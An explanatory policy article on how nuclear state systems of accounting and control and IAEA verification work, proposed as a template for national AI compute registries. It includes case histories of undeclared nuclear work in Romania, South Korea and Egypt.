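# State systems of accounting and control as a template for national compute registries

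## Nuclear safeguards and AI chips: the background

Nuclear safeguards are the measures the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nuclear material declared as peaceful stays in peaceful use and that states have left nothing undeclared. The IAEA starts with records that plant operators keep and a government body in each country collects and passes on, rather than with its own count. The national rules, records and bodies that track the material make up a state system of accounting for and control of nuclear material (SSAC, or "state system").

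Since about 2020, AI policy researchers have proposed a similar system for AI chips, the specialised processors on which companies train and run large AI models. A compute registry would be an official record of who holds such chips above some threshold, where the chips are and how they changed hands. ("Compute" means computing capacity, counted in chips or in operations performed.) Nuclear accounting is an obvious place to look for a template because it has been practised for half a century and some of its failures are instructive.

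### Why governments track nuclear material

A nuclear weapon needs plutonium or high enriched uranium, and a civil nuclear programme can produce either. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent of the isotope uranium-235, which sustains a chain reaction, and about 99.3 percent of uranium-238, which does not. An enrichment plant raises the share of uranium-235. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) classes uranium below 20 percent uranium-235 as low enriched and uranium at or above 20 percent as high enriched, which a weapon maker could use directly. Reactors convert some of the uranium-238 in their fuel into plutonium, and a reprocessing plant can separate that plutonium from the spent fuel. Because the same plants can serve power stations and weapons programmes, safeguards track where the material goes to distinguish one use from the other.

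The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of nuclear material from which it cannot rule out that a state could make an explosive device. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or high enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. The IAEA also estimates how quickly a state could turn nuclear material into metal parts for a weapon. It would take seven to ten days for plutonium already in metal form, one to three months for plutonium in spent fuel, and three to twelve months for low enriched or natural uranium. These estimates err on the short side because they assume that the necessary plants exist and that the other parts of the weapon have been made and tested. They bear on how often inspectors have to look, since finding a discrepancy is of little use if the state has already had time to make the parts.

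### What the treaty requires

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (the Non-Proliferation Treaty) entered into force in 1970. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), which had all exploded a nuclear device before 1967. Article II bars every other party from making nuclear weapons or obtaining them from others. Article III requires those parties to accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in all their peaceful nuclear activities, on their own territory or anywhere else under their control. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) publishes the text as *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*.

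Article IV confirms that these states keep the right to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and Article III says that safeguards must avoid hampering their economic or technological development. The treaty also bars all parties from supplying nuclear material, or equipment specially designed for processing it, to a state without nuclear weapons unless safeguards will cover the material.

The treaty leaves the procedures to a separate agreement between the state and the IAEA, the comprehensive safeguards agreement. Its template is the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), which specialists call INFCIRC/153 after its document number. A comprehensive agreement covers all the nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, while an older type covers only listed items, such as one imported reactor. At the end of June 2025 the IAEA counted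 191 states with safeguards agreements of some kind in force. Of the 190 states where the IAEA applied safeguards in 2024, 182 had comprehensive agreements, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The treaty does not oblige the five nuclear-weapon states to accept inspection, but they have made voluntary offers, listing civil plants from which the IAEA selects some to inspect.

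### Operator, state, IAEA

According to an IAEA article, the basic idea of the committee that drew up the template in 1970 was that a national organisation in each state would, as far as possible, lay the foundations for international safeguards. The resulting system has three levels.

The operator, meaning the organisation that runs a reactor, fuel plant or store, keeps the primary records. The IAEA's *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols* (2016) compares this record-keeping to a bank's. Each part of a plant has an account with an opening balance, and the operator adds material that arrives and subtracts material that leaves. The operator also periodically takes a physical inventory to check whether the material present matches the recorded balance.

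Operators send their figures to the national authority, the government body that runs the state system. Its staff check that the figures are correct and complete, put them into the agreed format and submit them to the IAEA. The first report, an inventory of all nuclear material subject to safeguards, is due within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement enters into force. The authority also has many other duties, including licensing and controlling imports and exports.

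The IAEA then verifies the state's reports. Under the template, it must make full use of the state system and avoid duplicating the state's work unnecessarily, but it must also take its own measurements and reach its own conclusions. Inspectors compare the operator's books with the state's reports, count and measure items, and use seals and cameras to learn whether anyone has moved material between visits. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports nearly 3,000 field verifications, nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and more than 24,000 verified seals for 2025.

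Inspectors do not have to measure every item. To decide how many to draw at random, the IAEA uses the formula

n = N(1 − β^(1/D)),

where N is the number of items on the list, D is the number that a diverter would have to empty to collect the amount of concern, and β is the accepted risk of drawing none of the emptied ones. Suppose that a store lists 200 canisters, each with one kilogram of plutonium. A diverter who wants one significant quantity must empty eight. If the IAEA accepts a 5 percent risk of missing them, the formula gives 63 canisters. (This takes measurement error as negligible. A diverter who skims a little from many canisters forces the inspectors to use finer instruments.) The whole calculation depends on N. A canister that never appeared on the list has no chance of being in the sample, however many the inspectors draw.

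A state can also supply too little information for any calculation. Countries with very small amounts of nuclear material may sign a small quantities protocol, which suspends most of the procedures but not the duty to maintain a state system. The original version did not require an initial inventory report or access for inspectors. In 2024 the IAEA drew conclusions for 175 of 190 states, and the other 15 still had the original version.

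### Correctness and completeness

Diversion is the removal of declared material from its declared peaceful use, whether for weapons or for "purposes unknown". An operator who ships fuel assemblies to a secret workshop and leaves dummies in the storage pond has diverted them, and the IAEA can say so without finding a weapon. An undeclared activity is nuclear work that a state was required to report but did not. It can take place inside a declared plant. For example, staff at an inspected reactor might put unreported uranium in the core, irradiate it to produce plutonium, and then remove it.

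A declaration is correct if what the state declared is true, and complete if the state declared everything it had to. If a state reports 400 fuel assemblies in a pond and the pond holds 400, that count is correct. But the declaration is incomplete if the state left out a few kilograms of uranium held at a laboratory elsewhere.

For two decades safeguards concentrated on declared material at declared plants. After the 1991 Gulf War, it emerged that Iraq had run a large covert weapons programme, partly close to the research sites that the IAEA was inspecting. A year later IAEA investigators found that North Korea was hiding information about its past production of nuclear material. *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), an Office of Technology Assessment study for the US Congress, describes both cases. In February 1992 the IAEA's Board of Governors affirmed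 that comprehensive safeguards agreements give the agency the right and obligation to verify that states' declarations are complete as well as correct. The IAEA concedes, however, that its tools under those agreements were limited.

The main remedy was the Additional Protocol, whose model text the Board approved in 1997. Under this further agreement, a state reports on more of its nuclear industry, from uranium mines to research that involves no nuclear material, and admits inspectors to more places. Environmental sampling means collecting traces, usually from surfaces, that laboratories can analyse for signs of what people have handled there. The IAEA may seek a special inspection, beyond the routine ones, when the information from a state leaves a question unanswered.

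Completeness remains harder to establish. In 2024, 137 states had both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol, and Nuclear Engineering International reports that the IAEA found all nuclear material in peaceful use in 75 of them. For 61 others, it could conclude this only for declared material, because its evaluation of possible undeclared material was unfinished. These figures suggest that confirming a list takes far less time than confirming that nothing is missing from it, though they do not measure failure, since some of the protocols are much newer than the model text.

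### AI chips and the case for counting them

An AI chip is a processor, most often a graphics processing unit (GPU), that performs many simple calculations in parallel. Training a large model requires thousands of these chips working together. Signals take longer to travel between distant chips, so companies mount the chips in racks and wire the racks together in data centers, which are large buildings supplied with large amounts of power and cooling. Developers often rent capacity from a compute provider, usually a cloud company, and own neither the building nor the chips.

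The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief by independent scientists, argues that a government that wants to know who is training powerful models can track hardware more easily than data or algorithms, which anyone can copy. Large clusters are hard to hide, governments can withhold chips, and a chip's capacity can be measured in operations per second. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes roughly 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips, so a system of checks would need the cooperation of only a few firms.

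A 2023 article in the magazine Asterisk, written in a personal capacity by an employee of the AI developer Anthropic, describes how a registry of advanced chips could work. Manufacturers already mark these chips with unique numbers that are relatively hard to remove. A registry would pair each number with an owner, and its keeper would update the entry whenever the chip changed hands, broke or went out of service. The author names fissile material, company shares and cars as precedents, and thinks a government agency is the most plausible keeper.

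Chips are easier to account for than uranium in one respect, because they can be counted individually and each has a serial number. Much nuclear material is powder or liquid, and every measurement of it has an error that can hide small losses. By the IAEA's formula, if 1,000 chips are missing from a declared stock of 100,000, checking about 300 at random gives a 95 percent chance of detecting the loss, provided that nobody can forge the serial numbers. As with the canisters, the check cannot detect chips in an undeclared data center.

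In other respects, chips are harder to safeguard than nuclear material. A figure like 8 kilograms of plutonium has some basis in physics, but no physical constant determines how many chips are dangerous, and the number needed to train a given model falls as training methods improve. Ownership records also don't show how chips are used. The Asterisk article notes that a company with a great many chips may have spread them over many small projects, and it therefore proposes that developers register large training runs as well. The user may also be in a different country from the chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that developers can rent data center capacity in another jurisdiction to escape controls that depend on location. Developers might also train a model on many scattered, weaker machines. In 2023 the Asterisk article judged this too inefficient to undermine the case for tracking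 chips, but that judgment was based on the techniques of the time.

As of late 2026, no treaty obliges states to declare their AI chips, and no international body verifies such declarations. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes an international reporting system only as a model under discussion. In that system, developers would notify their host government or a designated international body before training a highly capable model, and compute providers would check the notice before releasing capacity. Some engineers hope to build verification into the chips, which would reduce the need to trust declarations. Expert estimates of what this would take range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to its being impossible. The board therefore expects any system to begin with simpler means, including self-reporting, but insists that self-reporting cannot replace outside verification.

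If governments ever create an inspectorate for compute, it would start as the IAEA does, with records kept by others. What would a state have to build for its declarations about compute to be worth checking?

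## What a state system of accounting and control does

For nuclear material, governments defined what a state system does in the early 1970s, mainly in four paragraphs of the template agreement, INFCIRC/153. Paragraph 7 requires a state to "establish and maintain" a system of accounting for and control of all nuclear material under its agreement. It also requires the IAEA to verify the system's findings independently, while taking "due account" of the system's technical effectiveness. Paragraph 31 contains the rule against duplicating the state's work. Paragraph 32 lists what the system must include, and paragraph 81 makes the system's quality one of the criteria the IAEA uses to decide how much to inspect.

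The word "findings" implies that a national authority does more than forward its operators' spreadsheets to the IAEA, because forwarding figures establishes nothing about them. If the authority has its own inspectors, IAEA guidance allows it to include their conclusions in the state's reports.

Specialists often use "SSAC" for the government office alone, but the term also covers the operators' own records and computer systems. Much of a state system is therefore inside the plants, so a government cannot create one simply by opening an office. The office still matters, and when the IAEA revised its safeguards glossary in 2022, it gave national and regional authorities their own section to reflect a greater emphasis on cooperation by states.

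### Regulations, an implementing body and a check on compliance

In November 1973 the IAEA convened a group of experts in Tokyo to discuss what a state system had to contain. *Systems of Accounting for and Control of Nuclear Material*, an IAEA article on the group's work, lists three basic elements to expect in any country: regulations, a body that implements them, and an organisation that ensures compliance.

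The regulations determine who may hold nuclear material, how much and for what purpose. They can also set the minimum accuracy of an operator's accounts, the number of physical inventories it must take, and the conditions on which the government may suspend or revoke its authorisation. A state needs such rules because the safeguards agreement binds the state, but other parties usually hold the material. The IAEA's *Safeguards Implementation Practices Guide on Establishing and Maintaining State Safeguards Infrastructure* (2018) treats the licence as an essential tool for making operators comply. In one country it cites, each facility operator must write a manual of its accounting procedures as a condition of its licence. The national authority judges whether the manual is good enough, and later audits the plant to confirm that the staff follow it.

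Who implements the regulations depends on who owns the industry. Where private companies run the plants, the government can delegate the accounting to them or place an independent organisation between them and itself. Where the state is the operator, the IAEA considers it important to draw a clear boundary between responsibility for running the plant and responsibility for accounting for the material. (This is the idea behind functional independence.)

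Ensuring compliance is the government's task, although several states can share one organisation, as Euratom's members do. Each state alone is responsible to the IAEA for the result, however it distributes the work, so it cannot excuse a false report by saying a contractor compiled it.

### What the system has to contain

The Tokyo group drew up ten requirements for a state with a full fuel cycle, meaning one with both power reactors and plants that enrich, convert, fabricate or reprocess material in bulk. Seven repeat measures in paragraph 32 almost word for word. An eighth, the division of the country's plants into material balance areas, comes from the opening of the same paragraph. The other two require the state to describe each plant's operations in enough detail for someone to evaluate the plant's accounts, and to define how the accounting staff relate to the rest of the organisation.

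A material balance area is the unit for which the books must balance. Its boundaries must allow the operator to determine how much material crosses them in each transfer and how much is inside at each inventory. Most facilities form a single area, but a large reprocessing plant may need several. The state must define its criteria for drawing the boundaries and select the key measurement points, where the material is in a form that can be measured. Operators report transfers across the boundaries to the IAEA through the national authority, but do not report ordinary movements inside them.

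Four of the requirements concern measurement. The state must have a system for measuring what each area receives, produces, ships, loses and holds. It must also evaluate the precision of those measurements, review differences between shippers' and receivers' figures, and estimate the material that nobody can measure directly, such as residue in pipework. Suppose a fuel plant receives a drum for which the shipper declared 100.0 kilograms of uranium, and finds 99.8. The plant first enters the shipper's figure and then reports an adjustment of 0.2 kilograms. One such difference means little, but only somebody who collected the differences would notice if every drum from that shipper came up short, which might be due to a badly calibrated scale or theft.

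Errors of this kind explain why the accounts of a bulk plant hardly ever balance exactly. The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008) gives the two basic equations:

book inventory = previous physical inventory + increases − decreases

material unaccounted for = book inventory − current physical inventory

A state system of accounting and control calculates how much nuclear material should be in an area and compares that amount with what the staff found there. The IAEA expects some difference in a plant that handles powder or liquid. The difference does not in itself indicate diversion, but it is an estimate of how much material might have been available to divert.

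The remaining requirements cover procedures for taking the physical inventory, a system of records and reports for each area, and a way to ensure that people follow the procedures. IAEA rules distinguish accounting records, which contain every change, measurement and correction, from operating records, which show where the figures came from. The operating records include instrument calibrations and a description of how the staff prepared and took the inventory. The operator must keep both for at least five years, so an inspector who doubts a figure can trace it to the original measurement.

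Paragraph 32 also calls for procedures for reporting to the IAEA. After the initial report, the state sends an inventory change report within 30 days of the end of any month in which material entered or left an area, or changed in certain ways inside it. Within 30 days of each physical inventory, it sends a material balance report, which contains the terms of the two equations above, and a physical inventory listing, which itemises every batch. The state must send a special report without delay if it believes it may have lost more than an agreed amount of material, or if a change in containment has made unauthorised removal possible.

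The volume of paperwork varies widely. In the IAEA guide's survey of five national authorities, one country with eight facilities filed about 7,000 lines of inventory changes a year, while two countries, each with two facilities, filed ten or fewer. A state that has only reactors and stores faces fewer than ten requirements. For instance, it need not report measurement uncertainties for its reactor fuel, because inspectors verify that fuel by counting identifiable items, as they would need to do with chips.

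### Level I and level II assurance

National authorities differ in how closely they check their operators. At level I, the authority confirms that operators can account for the material they hold, and may occasionally test their performance. According to the IAEA, most state systems went no further than this in the 1970s. At level II, the authority continuously verifies that the accounting has actually been effective. For example, a level I authority might approve a plant's scales, procedures and staff training, while a level II authority would also send its own staff to weigh the drums of material.

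Level II resembles the assurance the IAEA has to establish for itself, so two sets of inspectors may do the same work. When a state or a group of states such as Euratom reaches that level, the IAEA and the national or regional body need an arrangement to coordinate their visits.

INFCIRC/153 lets a good state system reduce the amount of inspection in two stages. Paragraph 80 first sets ceilings on routine inspection, in days on which one inspector has access to a plant. The allowance for a reactor is one sixth of an inspector-year of 300 days, which comes to 50 days. For a plant that handles plutonium, or uranium enriched to more than 5 percent, the IAEA uses the formula

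maximum inspector-days per year = 30 × √E,

where E is the plant's inventory or annual throughput, whichever is greater, in "effective kilograms". This unit weights material by its usefulness for weapons. A kilogram of plutonium counts as one effective kilogram, and a kilogram of uranium enriched to 4 percent counts as 0.0016. A plant with a throughput of 400 kilograms of plutonium could therefore receive up to 600 inspector-days a year, twelve times the allowance for a reactor. The ceiling for such a plant never falls below 450 days.

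Paragraph 81 lists what the IAEA must consider when it chooses a level of effort below the ceiling. Some criteria concern the material and the plants, such as whether the material is loose or in countable items and how far the country depends on others for its supply. Another is the effectiveness of the state system. To judge this, the IAEA looks at how far the operators are functionally independent of the system, how many of the paragraph 32 measures the state has put in place, how promptly it reports, whether its reports agree with the IAEA's own verification, and how much material remains unaccounted for.

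A level II state benefits from looser IAEA detection targets. According to the IAEA article, the Board of Governors had accepted a higher threshold for the amount of missing material that the agency must be able to detect, provided that the state itself continuously verified to a stricter standard. The IAEA would also verify the physical inventory less often than the state did.

Measurement error limits how strict the state's standard can be. The smallest loss the state can aim to detect is about twice the standard error of its measurements, since it could not tell a smaller loss from noise. A plant that processes 2,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it with a standard error of 0.5 percent has an error of 10 kilograms on its yearly balance. The smallest detectable loss is therefore about 20 kilograms, well above the 8 kilograms that count as a significant quantity. If the plant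 instead closes its balance every three months, and the error shrinks in proportion to the amount processed, the threshold for each quarter falls to 5 kilograms, but the plant must take four inventories a year instead of one. Dividing the plant into smaller material balance areas has a similar effect and also helps show where a loss occurred, but it too adds to the work and cost of the state's inspectors.

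It is less clear how many inspections a better state system should save. The IAEA conceded at the time that nobody had quantified how stricter national criteria would improve its own conclusions, and that the differences between the two sets of criteria came mainly from negotiation. More recent IAEA guidance describes one practical way to save work, in which inspectors check a random sample of a national inspectorate's findings instead of repeating all its work. The survey of five unnamed countries is too small to represent the world, but it suggests that this substitution is far from universal. The authority with eight facilities listed about 58 physical inventory verifications and random or interim inspections, the kinds that the IAEA carries out, and six national inspections at those facilities. In that country, the state's inspectors were plainly not replacing most IAEA visits.

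The IAEA may also reverse the reduction if the state stops meeting its targets, raising its own effort up to the level it applies in countries that provide only level I assurance. However good a state system is, the IAEA keeps the duty to detect diversion. *Objectives, Diversion of Nuclear Material, and the IAEA Safeguards System* (Buechler 1983), a paper for an IAEA training course, explains that the agency cannot delegate this duty because the purpose of safeguards is to verify that the state has kept its word. The IAEA must therefore check the state's information no matter how thoroughly the state has already checked it.

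### One year at a reactor

In a hypothetical but realistic case, a power reactor and its fuel storage pond form one material balance area, which held 600 fuel assemblies at the last physical inventory. On 10 March, 52 fresh assemblies arrive from abroad. Each contains 450 kilograms of uranium enriched to 4 percent, so the shipment contains 23,400 kilograms of uranium, including 936 kilograms of uranium-235. This is about 37 effective kilograms, and the threshold for advance notice of an import is one effective kilogram, so the state has to tell the IAEA about the shipment before taking responsibility for it.

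The operator compares the serial numbers on the assemblies with the shipping papers and enters 52 receipts in its records. It passes the figures to the national authority, which checks them and must send the IAEA an inventory change report by 30 April. The report gives the quantities in grams of uranium and of uranium-235, using the shipper's figures. In June the operator sends 20 spent assemblies to a separate store in the same country, and the authority sends another inventory change report in July.

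In October the operator shuts down the reactor, moves 52 spent assemblies from the core to the pond and loads the fresh ones. Nobody reports these movements to the IAEA, because they take place within the area. But the reactor has consumed uranium and produced plutonium, and the state must report both as inventory changes. The operator calculates the quantities from the power the reactor generated.

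On 15 October, before the reactor restarts, the staff count every assembly in the area. According to the books, there should be 600 + 52 − 20 = 632. If the staff find 632, the material unaccounted for is zero, which is the normal result in a plant that handles only whole items. The state has until 14 November to send the material balance report and the list of batches. IAEA inspectors, who normally give a reactor a week's notice, compare the reports with the plant's records, count the assemblies and take their own measurements.

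If the staff find only 631 assemblies, somebody has to explain the gap. A clerk may simply have forgotten to log a shipment. But if each spent assembly contains 4.5 kilograms of plutonium, two missing assemblies would contain more than a significant quantity.

| Step | An error it can catch | An error it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Operator checks the delivery | The papers list 52 assemblies and the crates hold 51 | The factory has misstated the uranium inside an assembly |
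| National authority checks the operator's figures | A clerk has typed 25 instead of 52 | The operator and its papers agree on a false figure |
| IAEA compares the reports of the exporting and importing states | The importing state has left out a delivery | Neither state has reported the transfer |
| Operator takes the yearly inventory | An assembly has gone missing since the last count | A dummy carries the right serial number |
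| IAEA inspectors count and measure | A dummy stands in for real fuel | The fuel is at a site that nobody has declared |

A false shipment is harder to detect than a missing assembly. Suppose the operator removes one spent assembly in June and records 21 shipments to the store instead of 20. The book inventory falls to 631, the staff count 631 assemblies in October, and the reactor's account balances. The discrepancy appears only in the store's account, which shows 20 received. The national authority has both accounts and can notice the mismatch first, so collecting reports in one place is a form of verification.

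Buechler called a method of concealment "final" if it gives inspectors only one chance to detect it. His example is material that an operator falsely records as discarded. If inspectors miss the false record at the time, they have nothing to verify later. A dummy in the storage pond is only a temporary concealment, because inspectors have another chance to detect it at every inventory. Inspectors therefore have to examine what leaves an area as well as what remains.

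### Whom the system is meant to catch

The checks at the reactor work unless the operator, the store and the national authority all collude. The Tokyo group designed its requirements for cases without such collusion. It concluded that a state system is directed against diversion by "operators, individuals or groups within its jurisdiction", such as a plant manager who sells fuel or a technician who smuggles it out. The state is the victim of such a crime, so it has a strong reason to want accurate accounts.

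IAEA safeguards are instead directed at the state itself. Buechler listed operators, individuals and states as potential diverters, but explained that the agency has to guard against the state, with all its capabilities and resources. The agency considers the probability that a given state will attempt diversion to be small, but not zero. It does not try to determine who was responsible for a diversion.

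The IAEA must therefore be able to verify that the state has not understated what came in, overstated what went out, or overstated what it still has. Any of these would hide a loss in the balance. At the reactor, a government could report 51 receipts instead of 52, report 21 shipments instead of 20, or put a dummy in the pond. It could also tell the store to confirm the false shipment, so that all the records in the country match.

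Specialists divide the work differently. Larsen, Crawford and Gibbs, in *Comparison Between Nuclear Material Accounting and Control for Nuclear Security*, associate the state system with safeguards, where the potential diverter is the state, and assign thieves and terrorists to a separate domestic programme of accounting and control. The IAEA's 2008 handbook gives the state system both a national objective, to detect losses and unauthorised removal, and an international one, to provide the basis for IAEA safeguards. The disagreement is largely about labels, since all recognise both purposes. The Tokyo group's version is the more useful guide to what a national authority can do on its own, because an authority can take away a company's licence but can hardly police the government it belongs to.

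The two purposes lead to different designs. Larsen and colleagues point out that IAEA safeguards aim to detect losses on the scale of a significant quantity within months. A government worried about theft wants to notice the loss of a few grams quickly enough to recover them. It therefore prefers many small material balance areas, each with a person responsible for it, while the IAEA can sometimes treat an entire site as one. It also needs controls beyond record-keeping, such as a rule that nobody works alone with the material. In their view, a strong domestic programme supplies most of what a state needs for its reports to the IAEA, but a system built only to satisfy the IAEA will usually fail to protect the material from theft.

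The designers of a compute registry would face the same choice. A registry that helps a government find chips that a company has resold illegally serves the national purpose, and the government could judge for itself whether it works. Other governments would see the same registry as claims by the state they are worried about, so its technical quality would only partly reassure them. The criteria in paragraph 81 favor prompt reports, small discrepancies and agreement with what inspectors find at declared plants, but a state can meet all of them without declaring every laboratory.

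## Undeclared nuclear work in Romania, South Korea, Egypt and Taiwan

Romania, South Korea and Egypt all had comprehensive safeguards agreements but left nuclear work out of their reports to the IAEA, Romania for six years and the other two for more than twenty. Narrower agreements applied in Taiwan, where the hidden work was part of a state-directed weapons programme.

A national authority may miss undeclared nuclear work because nobody has told it, because it has no legal power over the people who hold the material, or because somebody has put false information in the records. The government may also be taking part in the concealment. A complicit government has an obvious reason to claim ignorance, so it matters in each case whether anybody else has confirmed the claim.

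### Romania

In December 1985 researchers in Romania separated about 100 milligrams of plutonium, an eighty-thousandth of a significant quantity, in laboratory-scale reprocessing experiments. The United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1992) reproduces the official account, a letter by Hans Blix, then the agency's Director General. *Romania Special Weapons*, by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), adds that the plutonium came from irradiated research reactor fuel and that the work took place in hot cells, shielded rooms for handling highly radioactive material.

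Romania did not report the experiments to the IAEA until 1992. Blix did not explain how the reactor's accounts had treated the irradiated fuel, so it is unclear whether someone falsified an entry or left the plutonium out.

He also named no officials and wrote only that the work dated from the former regime. According to FAS, Nicolae Ceausescu, the dictator who fell in 1989, had pursued a covert nuclear weapons programme, although little information about it is public. If the experiments belonged to that programme, people near the top of the state presumably knew about them in 1985, and only the later government was unaware of them. In the late 1980s the United States stopped supplying high enriched uranium for a Romanian research reactor because it suspected that Romania might have diverted it.

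The new government disclosed the work itself. On 29 April 1992 it sent the IAEA a special report and asked for a special inspection. The Board of Governors had affirmed two months earlier that the agency must verify the completeness of declarations, but Blix credited the Romanians with acting on their own initiative. The inspection confirmed the experiments, and in June he reported them to the Board as non-compliance. The Board was satisfied that Romania had corrected the failure and thanked its government. It still had the case reported to the UN Security Council and General Assembly "for information purposes", because the IAEA's statute requires the Board to report non-compliance.

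### South Korea

Much more is known about South Korea's undeclared work, mainly from the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004), which Blix's successor, Mohamed ElBaradei, submitted to the Board that November. Most of the work took place at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI).

Between 1979 and 1981, South Korean researchers tested a chemical method of enrichment on 700 grams of uranium dioxide powder. They wanted to show that it could reach the 3 percent uranium-235 that power reactors need, but they reached only 0.72 percent, barely above the natural level. In 1981, KAERI staff irradiated a small fuel assembly for 82 days in a research reactor in Seoul. Its five pins contained about 2.5 kilograms of depleted uranium, which has less than the natural share of uranium-235. The following spring, they dissolved the assembly and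 tried to separate the plutonium. South Korea estimated that the assembly had contained 0.7 grams of plutonium, less than a ten-thousandth of a significant quantity, and that less than 40 milligrams ended up in the solution. The plutonium was about 98 percent plutonium-239, a composition well suited to weapons.

Later in the 1980s two laboratories produced about 154 kilograms of natural uranium metal. In 2000 KAERI used 3.5 kilograms of it to test laser enrichment. This method vaporises the metal and uses lasers tuned to give an electric charge only to the uranium-235 atoms, which a charged plate can then collect. The tests produced 200 milligrams of enriched uranium, with an average enrichment of 10.2 percent and a peak of 77 percent, which is well into the high enriched range. The product contained about 20 milligrams of uranium-235, roughly a millionth of the amount in a significant quantity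 of high enriched uranium. The IAEA counted at least ten related experiments between 1993 and 2000.

South Korea's reports left out the uranium metal and the laser product but included the fuel assembly, so the entries for the assembly can be compared with what the staff were doing.

| Date | What happened to the assembly | What South Korea reported |
|---|---|---|
| July 1981 | Staff moved it to the reactor in Seoul | The transfer, correctly |
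| July to December 1981 | The reactor irradiated it | The irradiation |
| April and May 1982 | Staff dissolved it and worked on the solution | Nothing |
| 31 May 1982 | It no longer existed as an assembly | A physical inventory listing that placed it in the reactor core |
| 30 September 1983 | Its uranium and plutonium were in solution | A measured discard of an *unirradiated* assembly |
| 1987 | Staff moved the solution to KAERI's site in Daejeon | Nothing |

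The discard entry contradicted South Korea's own earlier report that the assembly had been irradiated, yet it seems to have raised no alarm at the time. It is a real instance of what Buechler called a final concealment, because once the assembly was off the books no later inventory would look for it. (A data center that wrote off working chips as scrap would leave a registry with the same problem.)

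Two decades later, inspectors had little left to examine. South Korean officials said no operating records of the plutonium experiment remained. The IAEA verified 133 kilograms of uranium metal, but it could not confirm how much the laboratories had made because South Korea had dismantled them in 1994. Other material supposedly came from ore in a former coal mine, but samples contained depleted uranium, which does not occur naturally. In November 2004 the agency was still assessing South Korea's explanation.

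South Korea said its government had neither known of nor authorised the experiments. It said only KAERI's president had authorised the laser enrichment, which involved about 14 scientists and was part of a wider project on separating the isotopes of non-nuclear elements, and that the plutonium experiment had merely served the scientists' curiosity. Kang, Suzuki and Hayes (2004), in *South Korea's Nuclear Mis-Adventures*, accepted the core of this account two months before ElBaradei's report. They described an institute that hid its work from the Ministry of Science and Technology, which was responsible for reporting to the IAEA, and suggested that the nuclear establishment might be as poorly regulated as the country's banks. They considered a government plan to obtain weapons material unlikely, given the experiments' tiny scale and lack of planning.

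They also noted that the South Korean state had sought a nuclear weapons capability in the 1970s, and that rumours of the plutonium work had circulated in American intelligence since the early 1980s, while the ministry seemed not to know of it until 2003. ElBaradei reported South Korea's claim of ignorance without endorsing it. The IAEA said it would investigate further who had authorised the laser experiments. The claim of ignorance is plausible, but it remains the government's own account.

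The IAEA first detected signs of South Korea's plutonium work in November 1997, when it found two particles of irradiated depleted uranium with plutonium in samples from the hot cells beside the Seoul reactor. Because the technique was new, the agency treated the result with caution and did not raise it with South Korea until December 1999. South Korea did not acknowledge any plutonium separation. A later set of samples confirmed the finding in October 2003, and the IAEA asked for an explanation. South Korea admitted the experiment on 31 March 2004, more than six years after the IAEA found the first particles.

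The IAEA also asked to visit KAERI's laser centre as a "transparency measure", in December 2002 and again in April 2003, and South Korea refused both times. Inspectors visited the centre after the Additional Protocol entered into force in February 2004, but South Korea did not let them take environmental samples until it had submitted its first declaration under the protocol. It continued to say throughout this period that the laser programme used no nuclear material. The refusals do not prove that the ministry was hiding something, because a ministry that trusted its scientists might also have refused an optional visit. But if the ministry believed that no nuclear material was used, it had apparently taken the institute's word without checking.

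KAERI told the ministry about the laser enrichment in June 2004, and South Korea declared it to the IAEA on 23 August. Kang and colleagues think KAERI reported it because sampling under the Additional Protocol would probably have exposed it anyway. The declaration was incomplete. Inspectors later discovered some of the metal production, and South Korea disclosed the chemical enrichment in October only after the IAEA had asked about it based on open sources.

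South Korea then filed the missing reports, gave inspectors access to people and places, and let them seal the dismantled equipment. The IAEA concluded in its safeguards report for 2007 that all nuclear material in the country was in peaceful use.

### Egypt

Egypt's omissions began with its first declaration in 1982, which left out 67 kilograms of imported uranium tetrafluoride (a compound one step short of the gas that enrichment plants use), 9.5 kilograms of imported thorium compounds, 3 kilograms of uranium metal and some fuel rods containing uranium enriched to 10 percent. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA*, a news report on the findings that ElBaradei gave the Board in February 2005, Egyptian researchers irradiated small amounts of natural uranium 16 times between 1990 and 2003 in two research reactors that were under IAEA safeguards. They also irradiated thorium, which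 a reactor can turn into uranium-233, another possible weapons material. They dissolved the irradiated material, a key step towards separating plutonium, but did not extract any plutonium or uranium from it.

Egypt had not declared the laboratories where they did this. It also had not declared a pilot plant that it had ordered from a foreign company in the late 1970s for separation experiments. In 1987 staff tested the plant with unreported uranium, but Egypt could not complete it.

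Material left out of an initial inventory is especially hard to find by accounting, because all later balances start from that inventory. If 67 kilograms are never recorded, staff can count accurately every year and find no discrepancy, as long as they store the unrecorded drums outside the area being counted.

Someone at Egypt's Atomic Energy Authority, which ran the state system, very likely knew about the experiments, because its current and former officials had described them in publications. Those officials may not have compiled the reports to the IAEA. Egypt attributed its failures to "differing interpretations" of its obligations, particularly about small quantities used in research.

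According to *The IAEA Reports on Egypt* (Goldschmidt, 2009), Egypt's Atomic Energy Authority gave the IAEA another explanation in 2004, saying that it lacked the power to control all nuclear material and activities in the country effectively. Pierre Goldschmidt, who had earlier headed the IAEA's safeguards department, was quoting the agency's restricted report for 2008. A lack of power could well explain unreported material held by bodies that the authority could not compel, but it is a poor explanation for experiments that the authority's own officials had described in print.

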